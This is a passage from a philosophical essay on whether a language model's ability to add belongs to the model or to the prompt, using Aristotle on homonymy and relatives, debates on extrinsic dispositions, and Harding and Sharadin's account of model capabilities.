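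It is less clear that things are always comparable when a word has a single meaning. The *Topics* says that they are, but in the *Physics* Aristotle considers some apparent exceptions. "Double" seems to mean the ratio of two to one for both water and air, yet he says that water and air cannot be compared by it. He then wonders whether such words are homonymous, and does not clearly settle the matter. If the exceptions are genuine, a failed comparison is poor evidence of homonymy. But the objection to the homonymy reply requires only that homonymy prevents comparison, and the knife and the note are good evidence for that.

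The second invented model, N, gets 70 of the 100 additions right under either prompt. A buyer who has prompt A ready for M and prompt B ready for N will want to know which combination adds better. The obvious answer is M with prompt A, by 94 to 70. But if "adds well" means one thing under prompt A and another under prompt B, as the homonymy reply claims, the question is as confused as the one about the bread knife and F sharp. We could still say that M adds better than N under prompt A and worse under prompt B, but we couldn't compare adding across the two prompts.

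A defender of the reply can answer that the scores are comparable even if "adds well" is not, just as heights in feet are comparable between Lilliput and Brobdingnag. This is fair, but it relies on the term "gives the right sum", which has the same meaning under both prompts and is most of what the buyer meant by "adds". The Gulliver example has the same weakness, because "tall" means the same thing in "more than six inches tall" and "more than eighty feet tall".

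Generalisation also becomes harder. Plato thought that one Form of Goodness makes all good things good. Aristotle replied that goodness is something different in each category (Tolkiehn 2020, *The Notions of Homonymy, Synonymy, Multivocity, and Pros Hen in Aristotle*). It is the moderate amount in quantity, virtue in quality, and the favourable opportunity in time. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* he objects to Plato's view on the ground that there is no single science of the good. If "capable" were like this, there would be no single science of capability, and perhaps a separate one for every prompt. Evaluators could still find by experiment that models with high scores under prompt A tend to have high scores under prompt B, but this would be a correlation between two properties, like height and weight. Success under prompt A would not be direct evidence of the ability that people ask about under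 prompt B.

### Several meanings that depend on one

Aristotle thought some words fall between "sharp", whose meanings have little in common, and "animal", which has one meaning for men and oxen. His standard example is "healthy". Exercise is healthy because it produces health, a clear complexion is healthy because it is a sign of health, and a body is healthy because it has health. Modern scholars often call this core-related homonymy. Ward's list of such words includes "good", "nature", "cause" and "life".

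In Comay del Junco's account, the dependence runs in one direction. A definition of "healthy exercise" has to mention health, but a definition of health need not mention exercise. The connection must also not be contrived. Christopher Shields, another scholar of Aristotle, shows that without this requirement, one could connect the two senses of "bank" by defining a financial bank as a place within several hundred miles of a river bank where people conduct certain transactions.

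Core-related homonymy would supply much of what the reply lacks. According to Tolkiehn, Aristotle allows in the *Metaphysics* that one science can study things that share no common kind, if they all depend on one principle. So there might still be a science of capability even if "capable" had many meanings.

It is less certain that things could still be compared. The *Topics* treats "healthy" as homonymous, while the *Metaphysics* says that words of this sort are not applied homonymously. G. E. L. Owen thought that Aristotle had changed his mind, whereas Shields thinks that the *Metaphysics* excludes only the accidental kind of homonymy. The passage about the pen and the wine does not settle the question, because it survives in two versions. One says that whatever is not synonymous is not comparable, which would rule out comparing healthy things. The other says that whatever is not homonymous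 is comparable, which would allow the comparison if healthy things form a class of their own. Comay del Junco prefers the second version, partly because the rest of the chapter speaks only of homonymy.

Her main evidence comes from Aristotle's *Protrepticus*, which survives in fragments. In it, he says that health is "more good" than healthy things. Shields objects that this compares their goodness, not their healthiness, and that "good" may have the same meaning for both. Comay del Junco answers that "good" also has two meanings, since health is good in itself and exercise is good because it produces health. I expect nobody would choose yoga classes over health if they could have health without them. Her answer seems right about this example, but it only supports ranking the central thing above the things that depend on it. Exercise and a clear complexion both depend on health, and the example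 gives no way to rank one against the other. If M's performances under prompts A and B both depended on some central capability, the example would give no way to rank them either.

It is unclear what the central meaning of "capable" would be. Some AI vocabulary works like "healthy". A strong model solves hard problems, a strong prompt helps it do so, and a strong score is a sign that it does. "Capable under prompt A" and "capable under prompt B" do not fit this pattern, because both describe the model M.

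One candidate for the central meaning of "capable" is being capable under at least one suitable prompt. But this defines the central meaning in terms of capability under a prompt, when the dependence should run the other way. Another candidate is whatever in M's weights enables it to get sums right. "Capable under prompt A" would then mean that prompt A brings this feature into use. The dependence now runs the right way, but M may have no single such feature. It might recall memorized answers under prompt A and carry digits under prompt B, so "capable" would refer to different things in the weights in each case.

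A better candidate is correct addition itself, which would have the role that health has for healthy things. M is capable under prompt A if it reliably gives correct sums when it receives prompt A, and likewise for prompt B. This assumes nothing about how M works inside. But exercise and complexion are related to health in different ways, since exercise produces health and complexion is a sign of it. M is related to correct addition in the same way under both prompts, and only the prompt differs. If one definition that includes the prompt as a variable will do, we don't need two meanings, even connected ones.

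### How far the reply succeeds

The reply is most useful when people are using the same word in different senses without realizing it. Aristotle recommends in the *Topics* that debaters separate the meanings of a word, because otherwise the questioner and the answerer may not have the same thing in mind. If one engineer says that M can add and another says that it can't, asking each which prompt they used may end the dispute. Separating meanings also exposes bad arguments. Tolkiehn gives a familiar example: the end is the purpose, death is the end of life, so death is the purpose of life. It is the same kind of mistake to argue that M must reason well because it is a reasoning model.

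"Large" could have several meanings even if it feels like a word with one. Aristotle observes in the *Physics* that some meanings are so closely related that they do not seem homonymous although they are. He suspects that even "much" and "equal" are homonymous. If "much" means "so much and more", then "so much" is a different amount in different cases, which is very close to the suggestion about six inches and eighty feet.

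In the *Categories*, however, Aristotle treats "great" and "small" as relative words that refer to an external standard. People call a mountain small and a grain large because they compare each with others of its kind. They say that there are many people in a village and few in Athens, although Athens has many times more. He does not suggest that the words have a new definition for each standard, so his account explains the same usage with fewer meanings. Bach (1998) warns in *Ambiguity* that gratuitous claims of ambiguity can make the solution to a philosophical problem too simple. He adds that ambiguity is easily confused with vagueness or with indexicality, the way in which what a word refers to depends on the occasion of speaking. "Here", for example, refers to a different place in every town but keeps the same meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many theorists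 find it useful to separate ambiguity from sensitivity to context.

A modern test also counts against the reply. In the test, which Viebahn describes in *Ambiguity and Zeugma*, philosophers put a supposedly ambiguous word in a sentence that requires both of its meanings at once and ask whether the sentence sounds odd. "The knife and the note are both sharp" sounds odd, but "Gulliver was large in Lilliput but not in Brobdingnag" sounds ordinary, and so does "M can add under prompt A but not under prompt B". This is only moderate evidence, because some philosophers object that the test fails when a word's meanings are related. For example, "the book is heavy but well written" sounds fine, although only a physical copy has a weight. *Ambiguity Tests, Polysemy, and Copredication* argues that this objection rests on controversial assumptions about such sentences, but accepts that the tests may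 be much harder to carry out than people had thought.

The strongest evidence against the reply is probably how easily people use these words in new contexts. Someone who knows what a sharp knife is still has to learn separately what a sharp note is. But a traveller who understands "large" in Lilliput needs only to know how tall people are in Brobdingnag to use the word correctly there. Likewise, an engineer who understands "M can add under prompt A" already understands the same claim about a prompt that nobody has written yet. If "can add" changed its meaning with every prompt, she would have to learn an unlimited number of meanings.

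## The relational reply: one meaning with a term left to fill in

If "adds well" means the same thing under every prompt, something else must explain why it seems true of M under prompt A and false under prompt B. The relational reply is that some words need a further term before they are true or false of anything. London, for example, is north of Paris and south of Edinburgh, but nobody concludes that "north" is ambiguous, or that London is only an image of something truly northern. "London is north" is incomplete because it doesn't say north of what. Philosophers call a word like "north" an incomplete predicate.

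### Filling in the missing terms

On this view, "equal" always means "equal to y in respect R", where y is the other thing and R is a respect of comparison, such as length. Line A from the Platonist's example is equal to B in length and unequal to C in length. "A is equal" and "A is unequal" seem to contradict each other only because they leave out y and R. Specifying y alone isn't enough, because A and C may still be equal in thickness.

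The relational reply is that the Platonist is right that "equal" means the same thing for every line, but wrong to infer that a line is not strictly equal because it is equal in one comparison and unequal in another. A is equal to B in length without further qualification, so A strictly has the property of being equal to B in length. Nothing, whether a line or a Form, can be equal without being equal to something, which is why Aristotle objected that a Form of Equal would need something to be equal to.

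For M, the missing term is the prompt. Let s(x, p) be the number of additions out of 100 that model x gets right under prompt p. Then s(M, A) = 94 and s(M, B) = 41, while the second invented model, N, scores 70 under both. If "adds reliably under p" means that s(x, p) is at least 90, then M adds reliably under A but not under B, in the same sense of the words. A buyer can also compare M under A (94) with N under B (70), a comparison that the homonymy reply made hard to understand. The threshold is another term to fill in, since an accountant would want one higher than 90.

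### Comparison classes

"He is tall" is a complete English sentence, whereas "equal" looks unfinished without "to". Some linguists nevertheless give "tall" a further term, the comparison class, which is the group the speaker is judging against. *Can children tell us something about semantics of adjectives?* describes one such account, by the linguist Ewan Klein, in which "tall" works like a function that takes a comparison class and sorts its members into those that count as tall and those that do not. The same man can count as tall among Italian men but not among basketball players. The function may also leave some members unsorted, which is how Klein explains borderline cases.

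Stating the comparison class therefore removes the apparent contradiction but leaves some vagueness. M definitely came third of the seven, but there may be no definite answer to whether that makes it strong among them.

Speakers usually leave the class unsaid, and listeners can guess it wrong. Suppose M's developer calls it a strong model, meaning strong among models small enough to run on a phone. A reader who compares M with all existing models will think this true statement is false. The developer and the reader both understand the word "strong", but they have different classes in mind.

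### Aristotle on relatives

In the *Categories*, Aristotle gives "superior" and "double" as examples of relatives because we explain each by reference to something else. He also counts "equal" and "unequal" as relatives, and observes that they come in degrees, while "double" does not.

Every relative has a correlative, and each refers to the other, so a master is the master of a slave and a slave is the slave of a master. This works only if the correlative has the right name. In the Internet Classics Archive translation, Aristotle warns that the connection fails if someone defines a slave in relation to a man or a biped. A slave's master may be a man, but a man need not have a slave. Where no suitable word exists, he is willing to make one up. He calls a wing the wing of a "winged" thing rather than of a bird, since other creatures also have wings.

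He also explains how to find the right correlative. If we set aside everything incidental to the master, such as having two feet or being human, and keep only his being a master, the slave is still his slave.

Hands were a problem for the definition. A hand is somebody's hand, so it seems to be a relative, yet Aristotle classed hands as substances. He then offered a second account, on which being a relative is the same as being related to something in a certain way. Many commentators since antiquity have thought this replaced the first account, but Duncombe argues in *Aristotle's Categories 7 adopts Plato's view of relativity* that it did not. Aristotle says the first account applies to all relatives but does not say it applies to anything else, and in the *Topics* he treats the two accounts as covering the same things. This is good evidence that he kept both. If he did, it is harder to see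 how the second account was supposed to help with hands.

### When a relation makes a thing what it is

On a permissive understanding, a thing is a relative if it bears some relation to something. Achilles is a relative because he is faster than Hector, but so is everything else, as Duncombe points out, because everything is the same as or different from something. On a stricter understanding, which Duncombe finds in both Plato and Aristotle, a thing is a relative only if its relation to something constitutes it, meaning that the relation makes it what it is. Achilles is not a relative in this sense, since he could be Achilles without being faster than anyone, but "the faster runner" is, because nobody can be the faster runner without a slower one.

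On the stricter view, each relative also has exactly one correlative, which must be general enough to cover every case. In Plato's *Symposium*, Socrates asks about a brother considered only as a brother, and Agathon agrees that he is the brother of a brother or sister. Duncombe takes this to mean that a brother's correlative is a sibling. Being a brother cannot mean being the brother of Paris, as Hector is, because Agamemnon is also a brother and Paris is not his sibling.

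An incomplete predicate is more flexible, since any name can fill the gap in "larger than ...". On the ancient view, the larger thing is larger only than the smaller thing. The sceptic Sextus Empiricus saw a difficulty here. A one-cubit stick is larger than a half-cubit stick and smaller than a two-cubit stick. If it is "the larger", which relates only to "the smaller", how can it also be "the smaller"? The obvious answer, that it is larger than the first stick and smaller than the second, names particular sticks, which only the modern reading does.

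The ancient view suggests an explanation of Socrates' claim in the *Phaedo* that "the equal itself" never appears unequal, without assuming a second, invisible object. If we think of line A only as an equal and ignore everything else about it, nothing we are thinking of is unequal. This is close to what Socrates says, though we have only been thinking about A in a restricted way.

"The third-placed model" is a relative in the strict sense, but M is not, because its architecture and weights would be the same if it had no rivals and nobody ever used it. So M can truly be third even though its rank is not part of what makes it M.

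Aristotle's method of stripping away incidental features also helps fill in M's missing term. Suppose prompt A is long and polite and asks the model to show its working. If M scores just as well under every prompt that asks for working, the right term is "a prompt that asks for working", and the prompt's length and politeness are as incidental as the master's two feet. Aristotle could identify the incidental features from the definition of "master", but an evaluator would have to change one feature of the prompt at a time and test M again.

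### The duplicate test

A model's rank depends on what surrounds it in a way that its weights do not. Philosophers call the first kind of property extrinsic and the second intrinsic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Properties* (2002) starts from three descriptions of intrinsic properties by David Lewis. A statement that ascribes an intrinsic property to a thing is entirely about that thing. The thing has the property because of how it is, not because of how anything else is, and any perfect duplicate has the property too. Being an uncle and being six metres from a rhododendron are both extrinsic.

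The third description gives a simple test. Suppose two laboratories each hold an exact copy of M. The copies must have the same number of weights, the same value for every weight, and the same scores for possible next tokens given any input. With the same sampling settings, they must also share M's gap between prompts A and B. They can differ in who owns them, how many people use them, whether the software around them provides a web search, and how they rank if the laboratories choose different rivals.

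A relational property can be intrinsic. Having longer legs than arms, for example, is a relation between a person's own limbs, and a duplicate of that person would share it. Similarly, M's first layer may have more weights than its last. The relational reply can therefore be right about a property without showing that the property is extrinsic.

The test has to include possible duplicates as well as actual ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of being a popular man who weighs 500 kg. If no man weighs that much, no two actual duplicates differ in this property, even though popularity depends on other people. In the same way, if nobody had ever copied M, no actual duplicate would differ from it even in rank, so we have to consider copies that somebody could have made and put in other surroundings.

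Even with this correction, the test gives some odd results. Eddon (2011), in *Intrinsicality and Hyperintensionality*, discusses properties such as being David Lewis. Having this property seems to depend on nobody but Lewis, yet a duplicate of him would lack it, so the test counts it as extrinsic. The test gives the same result for being this very copy of M's weights. It also counts every property that all things must have as intrinsic, including being such that something heavier is possible. A similar property for models is having fewer weights than some possible model. If there is no largest possible model, every copy of every model has this property, although it seems to be partly about other models. Eddon concludes that an adequate account must distinguish between properties even when they necessarily belong to exactly the same things. But these cases give us no reason to distrust the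 test when the property is adding reliably under prompt A, which is neither the property of being a particular copy nor one that every model must have.

### Changing without changing

In Plato's *Theaetetus*, Socrates points out that he can become shorter than young Theaetetus within a year without losing any height, because Theaetetus grows. He also compares six dice with four, then with twelve. The six are more than the four and fewer than the twelve, although nobody has added to the six or taken any away. In *Relative Change*, Duncombe calls this mere relative change, because the relation changes while the thing itself does not change in any other way.

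The modern name, mere Cambridge change, comes from P. T. Geach. A thing undergoes a Cambridge change if a predicate is true of it at one time and not at another. The change is *mere* if none of the thing's intrinsic properties changes. Xanthippe became a widow when her husband Socrates died, which required no intrinsic change in her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers broadly agree that a real change requires a change in some intrinsic property.

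Duncombe presents the puzzle as three plausible claims that cannot all be true:

1. A change in a thing's relations is never a change in its intrinsic properties.
2. Nothing counts as a proper change in a thing unless it changes one of the thing's intrinsic properties.
3. A change in a thing's relations is sometimes a proper change in that thing.

He argues that Plato gave up the first claim. If a relation constitutes the largeness in Socrates, that largeness stops existing when the relation ends, so something in Socrates has changed. The Stoics gave up the second claim, and Aristotle gave up the third by treating relative changes as incidental. The first claim has exceptions, since a man whose arms grew longer than his legs would change both a relation and an intrinsic property. But Socrates is not such an exception, because his height stays the same.

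Aristotle's answer fits M's fall from first to third quite well. The fall resembles the case of the dice, and an engineer who searched M's weights for the cause would not find it there. Further training that altered the weights would be a real change in M. Other cases are easier to confuse with real change. Suppose a developer rewrites the standing instructions that a product adds to every user's message, and the answers get worse. Users will probably say the model has got worse. The product has changed, but M would still respond to each complete prompt as it did before.

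A mere Cambridge change can still matter a great deal. Xanthippe really was a widow, and M's developer may really lose customers.

### Can a power be extrinsic?

Most people would accept that a rank is extrinsic, but what a thing can do seems to come from how it is made. Philosophers discuss this question in terms of dispositions. A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions, such as a glass's fragility, its tendency to break when struck. The glass is fragile even if nothing ever strikes it. Lewis and several others held that all dispositions are intrinsic.

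McKitrick's doctoral thesis, *The metaphysics of dispositions* (1999), argues that some dispositions are not intrinsic. Her example is vulnerability, which a thing can lose without changing in itself if somebody builds a fortress around it. Park (2017), in *Against Extrinsic Dispositions*, describes and attacks a longer list of examples from one of her later papers. A key can no longer open a certain door after someone changes the lock, although the key itself is the same. Bombers could destroy a city until its government builds a perfect air defence outside it. Saturn is visible on a clear night but not when clouds cover the sky. A bag of sugar weighs less on the Moon than on Earth, although its mass is the same.

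McKitrick supports these examples with four marks of a disposition. A disposition has a characteristic manifestation, such as breaking, and certain circumstances typically bring that manifestation about. If something has the disposition, it is typically true that the manifestation would occur in those circumstances. And people can name the disposition with a phrase such as "the disposition to break when struck". Having enough of these marks is good evidence that a property is a disposition, and the key's power to open the door has all four.

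### Park's objections

Park argues that the key never loses its power, because it would open the door if someone put the old lock back, just as an unstruck glass would break if someone struck it. But nearly any key would open my front door if a locksmith first fitted a matching lock, and it would be strange to conclude that nearly every key can open that door. Park needs some limit on which changes to the surroundings count, and he does not give one.

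His treatment of the city has a similar weakness. He says that the city is still vulnerable behind its defences because it *would be* vulnerable if someone destroyed them, but this suggests that it is not vulnerable now. His comparison between bombs striking the city and a hammer striking a glass is stronger. The city would collapse if bombs hit it, and so would an exact duplicate. But whether it would collapse if an enemy *sent* bombers depends on the air defence. These are different properties, and "vulnerable" could refer to either. The same is true of a model whose developer adds a filter to block dangerous answers. The weights may still produce such an answer to a given prompt, but a user who sends that prompt won't receive it.

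Park also appeals to Ockham's razor, the principle that we should not assume more kinds of thing than we need. On his reading, McKitrick holds that extrinsic dispositions cause nothing, so they explain nothing and we can do without them. But in the passage he quotes, McKitrick says only that we cannot show that an extrinsic disposition has effects by identifying it with an intrinsic property. In her thesis, she argues that dispositions can be causes.

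In another argument, Park imagines a universe that contains only a piece of glass. The glass is surely fragile, but Park thinks McKitrick must deny this because there are no circumstances there in which it could break. But she asked whether any circumstances *would* typically make it break, and being struck is one, even if nothing exists to strike it. The example also concerns fragility, which McKitrick can agree is intrinsic, so it does not show that a key alone in the universe could open a particular door.

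On Park's own definition, a thing has a disposition if, under some condition, it would interact with another thing so that both change. When a hammer breaks a glass, for example, the hammer gets a few tiny scratches. Saturn does not change when an astronomer looks at it, so visibility is not a disposition on this definition. But M's weights do not change when M answers a question either, so M has no disposition to give the right sum. Only the computer that runs M could have one, since its memory does change. In ruling out Saturn's visibility, the definition seems to rule out too much, because much of what people want to know about M is how it would answer.

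### Writing the condition into the power

Much of this disagreement comes from describing a power without stating a condition that depends on the surroundings. For example, saying that a key "can open this door" leaves out the shape of the lock. If the description is "can open a lock of shape L" instead, it is true of any duplicate of the key, whatever lock is on the door today.

Weight is a numerical example of the same point. The force with which a resting object presses on a scale is W = m × g, where m is its mass and g is the local strength of gravity. A one-kilogram bag of sugar presses with about 9.8 newtons on Earth and about 1.6 on the Moon, so its weight is extrinsic. But even while the bag is on Earth, it is true that it would press with 1.6 newtons where g is 1.6, and the same is true of every duplicate. In general, what a thing does in its actual conditions may be extrinsic, but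 the whole pattern of what it would do in each set of conditions is intrinsic, provided the conditions include everything outside the thing that affects what it does.

"M gets its sums right in daily use" can be true of a copy of M in a laboratory that uses prompt A and false of a copy in one that uses prompt B. But "M would get about 94 of these 100 sums right given prompt A and these sampling settings" is either true of both copies or false of both. The ability that seemed to vary with context is therefore closely related to one on which the copies cannot differ.

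The neighbouring ability is intrinsic only if its description is complete. "M can name the current prime minister of Japan given a web search" doesn't specify what the search will return, and two copies of M may give different answers in different years. To make the ability intrinsic, we would have to include the search results in the description. The claim would then be about how M responds to a certain text, not about whether M can keep up with the news.

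The context can also include too much. A model may be able to translate an undeciphered script if the prompt contains the translation. Every copy of the model shares this ability, but it is only the ability to reproduce text from the prompt. Passing the duplicate test therefore does not show that an ability has any value or that we have named it correctly.

None of this refutes McKitrick. The key did lose the power to open that door, which matters to someone locked outside, even though the key still opens locks of shape L. Both powers exist, and Park and McKitrick disagree partly about which one "the power to open the door" refers to.

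### Does the ability belong to M?

Once we state the prompt and the sampling settings, "M adds reliably given prompt A" is true, and it stays true if we use M with prompt B tomorrow. This answers the Platonist, who said that M could not strictly have such a property.

However, the sentence mentions both a model and a prompt, and either can be its subject. "Prompt A gets reliable addition out of M" describes the same result, but as a power of the prompt. The duplicate test gives no reason to prefer M as the subject, because any exact copy of prompt A would also get about 94 right answers from M. If the description of the power includes M, the power is as intrinsic to the prompt as it was to the model.

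The ability might instead belong to the two together, as equality belonged jointly to two lines on Scaltsas's account. The philosopher Barbara Vetter has a similar theory of powers, which she calls potentialities. According to Metaphysics of Entanglement's *Vetter Ch4 handout*, she thinks things can have a potentiality jointly, and that joint potentialities give rise to extrinsic ones. A key and a door jointly have the potentiality for the key to open the door, and this gives the key an extrinsic potentiality to open that door. Joint potentialities often seem to rest on individual ones, such as the key's power to open locks of a certain shape. But Vetter offers no general rule about this, because some joint potentialities may emerge only from the combination.

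M and prompt A could contribute very unequally. If the prompt just asks for the sum in plain words, nearly everything specific to addition must come from M's weights. If the prompt includes a table of all the two-digit sums, M may only be looking up the answers. M could score 94 in either case, so an evaluator who knows the score but has not read the prompt cannot tell whether M is adding or looking up the answers.

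## When an ability shown only under some prompts belongs to the model

M scored 94 out of 100 under prompt A, but it might have looked up the answers in a table inside the prompt. It might also have been able to add reliably even when it scored 41 under prompt B. People also sometimes succeed at things they can't really do, and they often fail at things they can. Harding and Sharadin drew on philosophers' work on human abilities to decide when a machine learning model has a capability.

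### General and specific abilities

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) distinguishes general abilities from specific ones. A trained tennis player has the general ability to serve even when she is on a train with no racquet. She also has the specific ability when she is at the service line with a ball and a racquet, and nothing prevents her from serving. Similarly, M may have the general ability to add even though it lacks the specific ability to add reliably when it receives prompt B.

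The philosopher Simon Kittle also separates global abilities, which a person can exercise in a wide range of circumstances, from local ones. A tennis player who can serve only when there is no wind and nothing distracts her has a local ability. It is still a general ability, because she keeps it even on a train, where she can't serve. If M adds well only under prompt A, its ability is also local. Needing a special prompt makes an ability narrower and less useful, but it doesn't show that M lacks the ability.

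The Encyclopedia reserves the word "ability" for agents, so a glass has dispositions but no abilities. Harding and Sharadin assume that current models are not agents, but their account does not depend on this. They point out that people also say a particle detector is able to detect a particle.

### Masks and finks

A crystal glass full of styrofoam packing would survive a blow, yet it is still fragile. The packing is a mask, which stops the fragility from showing without removing it. A fink removes a disposition just when somebody is about to test it. The usual example is a fragile glass that would turn to steel just before anyone struck it. Both cases count against the simple idea that a thing is fragile if and only if it would break when struck.

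A filter that deletes a model's dangerous answers works like the packing, since the model still produces them. Prompt B may also be a mask, if it interferes with a skill that M can use under prompt A. Finks are harder to find, because processing a prompt does not alter M's weights, so no prompt can change M the way the glass changes into steel. If a company replaced M with a weaker model whenever a request looked dangerous, the user would not reach M, but M would stay the same.

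Any failure could be explained by saying that something masked the ability, and even a stone could be said to have a masked ability to add, so such claims need evidence. We call the packed glass fragile because it would break without the packing. Similarly, M's success under prompt A is evidence that prompt B masks an ability to add, unless prompt A did the addition for M.

### Able to do it if one would succeed on trying

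According to the simplest theory of ability, the conditional analysis, a person can do X if and only if she would do X if she tried. This gives the right answer in many ordinary cases. Most people would raise an arm if they tried, and would not lift a car.

But a good golfer sometimes misses an easy putt. She tried and failed, so the analysis implies that she couldn't make the putt. A defender of the analysis can reply that she kept her general ability to make such putts and lacked only the specific ability to make one on that occasion.

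Keith Lehrer's counterexample is harder to answer. He imagines being offered a bowl of candy that includes small red sugar balls, to which he has a pathological aversion, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. The conditional is true, because he would take one if he chose to. But the aversion stops him from choosing to, so he is unable to touch them. Roderick Chisholm had raised the same kind of objection in 1964, four years before Lehrer.

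Later theories try to repair the analysis. Romy Jaster requires success in a high enough proportion of the relevant situations in which the person intends to do X, so the golfer can miss a putt and still have the ability. Mandelkern and colleagues require that some "practically available" action would lead to X if the person tried it. Their theory can count someone who dances well but flails as soon as she tries to dance as able to dance, provided that she would dance if she tried an available alternative, such as following the music. It handles Lehrer's case only if choosing a red sugar ball is not available to the person in the case, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Mandelkern and colleagues do not explain what makes an action available.

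Michael Fara treats an ability as a disposition to succeed when one tries, which a person can still have when a mask or a fink is present. Randolph Clarke objects that this is not quite what people mean by ability. If something beyond my control would stop me from doing X, there is an ordinary sense in which I can't do X, however skilled I am. Perhaps Fara has described general ability and Clarke specific ability. A safety engineer has to know about both, since a filter may stop users from getting a dangerous answer, but somebody may later use the weights without the filter.

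### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists make a similar distinction between competence, the underlying capacity, and performance, what someone does with it on a given occasion. The terms come from the linguist Noam Chomsky. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) illustrates how performance can fail to reflect competence with one student who passes a test by cheating and another who knows the material but fails from anxiety. Psychologists watch for both problems, but people who study language models have looked almost exclusively for success without competence.

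Like the anxious student, a model may fail a test of an ability it has. One example, which the textbook by van Duijn and colleagues credits to Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2026), is a base model (one trained only to continue text) taking a false-belief test, which asks what a person with a mistaken belief will think or do. The model may be unable to answer in the required format but still assign a higher probability to the right continuation than to the wrong one. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) compares this kind of failure to that of young children, who often fail a test because of demands unrelated to the skill being tested. If such demands hurt small models more than large ones, an ordinary test will exaggerate the gap in ability between them.

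One of the theories of capability that Jo and Wilson describe has a number for each kind of student. A test-taker who has all the skills that a question requires still gets it wrong with some probability s, called the slip probability. One who lacks a required skill still gets it right with probability g, the guess probability:

P(correct) = 1 − s with the skills, and g without them

Either M has the skill of adding and made 6 mistakes in 100 questions under prompt A and 59 under prompt B, or it lacks the skill and got 94 and 41 answers right by luck or by some shortcut. Luck is not a serious possibility, because always answering 109, the most common sum of two two-digit numbers, would be right only about once in 90 questions. So even the score of 41 is strong evidence that M has some knowledge or skill relevant to addition, though it might be a memory of certain sums.

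### Reliability and the model that outputs random tokens

Harding and Sharadin think any account of capability must meet three requirements. They explain these with an imaginary man, Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries.

One requirement is reliability. If Kevin judges a single vase correctly, he may just have been lucky, so the more reliably he succeeds, the stronger the evidence that he has the ability. An extreme case is a model called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every token at random with equal probability. UNIFORM has some chance of writing anything a good language model might write, so if one success were enough for a capability, UNIFORM would have every capability that a good language model has. For example, with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, including "57", it has one chance in 50,000 of starting its answer to "What is 23 + 34?"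 with "57".

How reliably a model must perform a task to count as having the ability depends on the purpose. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts a task as feasible for a model only if the model's chance of success is above a set minimum, which separates a stable capability from lucky guesses. For hate speech, Harding and Sharadin note that we may be concerned if the model produces it in any situation.

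The same score can also result from different kinds of unreliability. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) describes a hypothetical model that attempts each of ten tasks four times. It might solve six tasks on every attempt and never solve the other four, or it might solve nine tasks on some attempts but no task on all four attempts. In the first case the model can't do four of the tasks, and in the second it can do nine of them unreliably. Similarly, M's score of 41 under prompt B could mean that M gets the same 41 sums right every time, perhaps those with no carrying, or a different 41 each time.

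Harding and Sharadin also require an account of ability to separate competence from performance. The model M should not lose an ability because somebody changed the prompt, just as Kevin does not lose his when the lights are dim.

### Why success under some prompt is not enough

The orthodox analysis, as Harding and Sharadin call it, meets both of these requirements. On this analysis, a model can do X if and only if it reliably does X under some background conditions. They believe that most people who work on machine learning have this in mind, but they reject it because it leaves out their remaining requirement, non-coincidence.

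Suppose Kevin has memorized the label of every vase in the test, or he sorts the worn vases from the well-preserved ones and the worn ones happen to be the forgeries. Either way, he succeeds reliably without detecting forgeries. Models have done both. BERT, an early language model from Google, scored well on tests of whether a conclusion follows from some premises, largely because it used shortcuts such as accepting a conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. It did worse on examples that researchers designed so the shortcuts would give the wrong answer. GPT-4 had memorized most of a well-known set of questions about cause and effect.

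Prompts make such coincidences easy to produce. If a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34, the model may well answer 57. That answer is correct, but it isn't evidence that the model can add. The same thing could happen on every question in a test, because Harding and Sharadin allow a prompting strategy to be any function that turns a question into an input. The strategy could work out each sum and tell the model to output the result. A model that obeyed would score 100 out of 100, and by the orthodox analysis it can add, even though the prompting strategy worked out every sum.

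### The condition about trying

Harding and Sharadin therefore borrow a condition from the conditional analysis. On their account, a model can do X if and only if there are some background conditions in which, across suitable questions, it reliably succeeds at X when its output is best explained by its being directed at X. When the output is best explained this way, they say that the model "tries" to do X, without claiming that it has a will or intentions.

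A good explanation predicts what would have happened if things had been different, and this suggests a test. The evaluator changes the input in ways that matter to the task and in ways that don't. If the model is trying to add, its output should change when the numbers change and stay the same when only the wording changes. Here is what one would expect from a model that answers 57 in each of three cases:

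| Input | If 24 replaces 23 | If "plus" replaces "+" | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What is 23 + 34?" | 58 | 57 | Adding |
| The same, after an order to output 57 | 57 | 57 | Repeating a number |
| The same, after an order to output a random number from 50 to 60 | Some number from 50 to 60 | Some number from 50 to 60 | Picking at random |

The test needs a small correction so that changing the numbers also changes their sum. Replacing 23 + 34 with 24 + 33 changes both numbers, but the right answer is still 57.

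Harding and Sharadin would evaluate a model by asking it many questions under several sets of conditions and discarding every output that fails the test of trying. If the remaining answers are reliably right under at least one set of conditions, the model has the capability. They warn against confident claims about a model that tries on only a narrow range of questions. Otherwise, a model that tries only on easy sums could appear better at arithmetic than it is, because its other outputs are discarded.

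### Two difficulties with the test

M creates a problem for the test. Suppose that prompt B is just a rewording of prompt A. The numbers are the same in both, so a model that is trying to add should give the same answers. But M must get at least 53 of the sums right under A and wrong under B. Read strictly, the test implies that M was not trying to add even when it answered those sums correctly. This is awkward because the account is supposed to allow a model to have an ability that it fails to show under a bad prompt.

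The obvious remedy is to allow only small changes of wording, such as "plus" for "+", and keep the rest of prompt A fixed. Harding and Sharadin's examples are all of this kind. They present the test as only one way to apply their definition, and would consider only changes that could occur in the setting where people will use the model. But they give no rule for when a small rewording becomes a new prompt.

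Systematic mistakes cause a different problem. A model that never carries when it adds would answer 57 to 23 + 34, which is correct, and 51 to 27 + 34, which should be 61. "It is adding without carrying" predicts all its answers, while "it is trying to add" predicts only about 55% of them, the share of sums that need no carrying from the units. If the best explanation is the one that predicts best, the model is succeeding at a different task rather than failing at addition. We could reinterpret any consistent mistake this way, and then a model could fail at a task only by making irregular mistakes.

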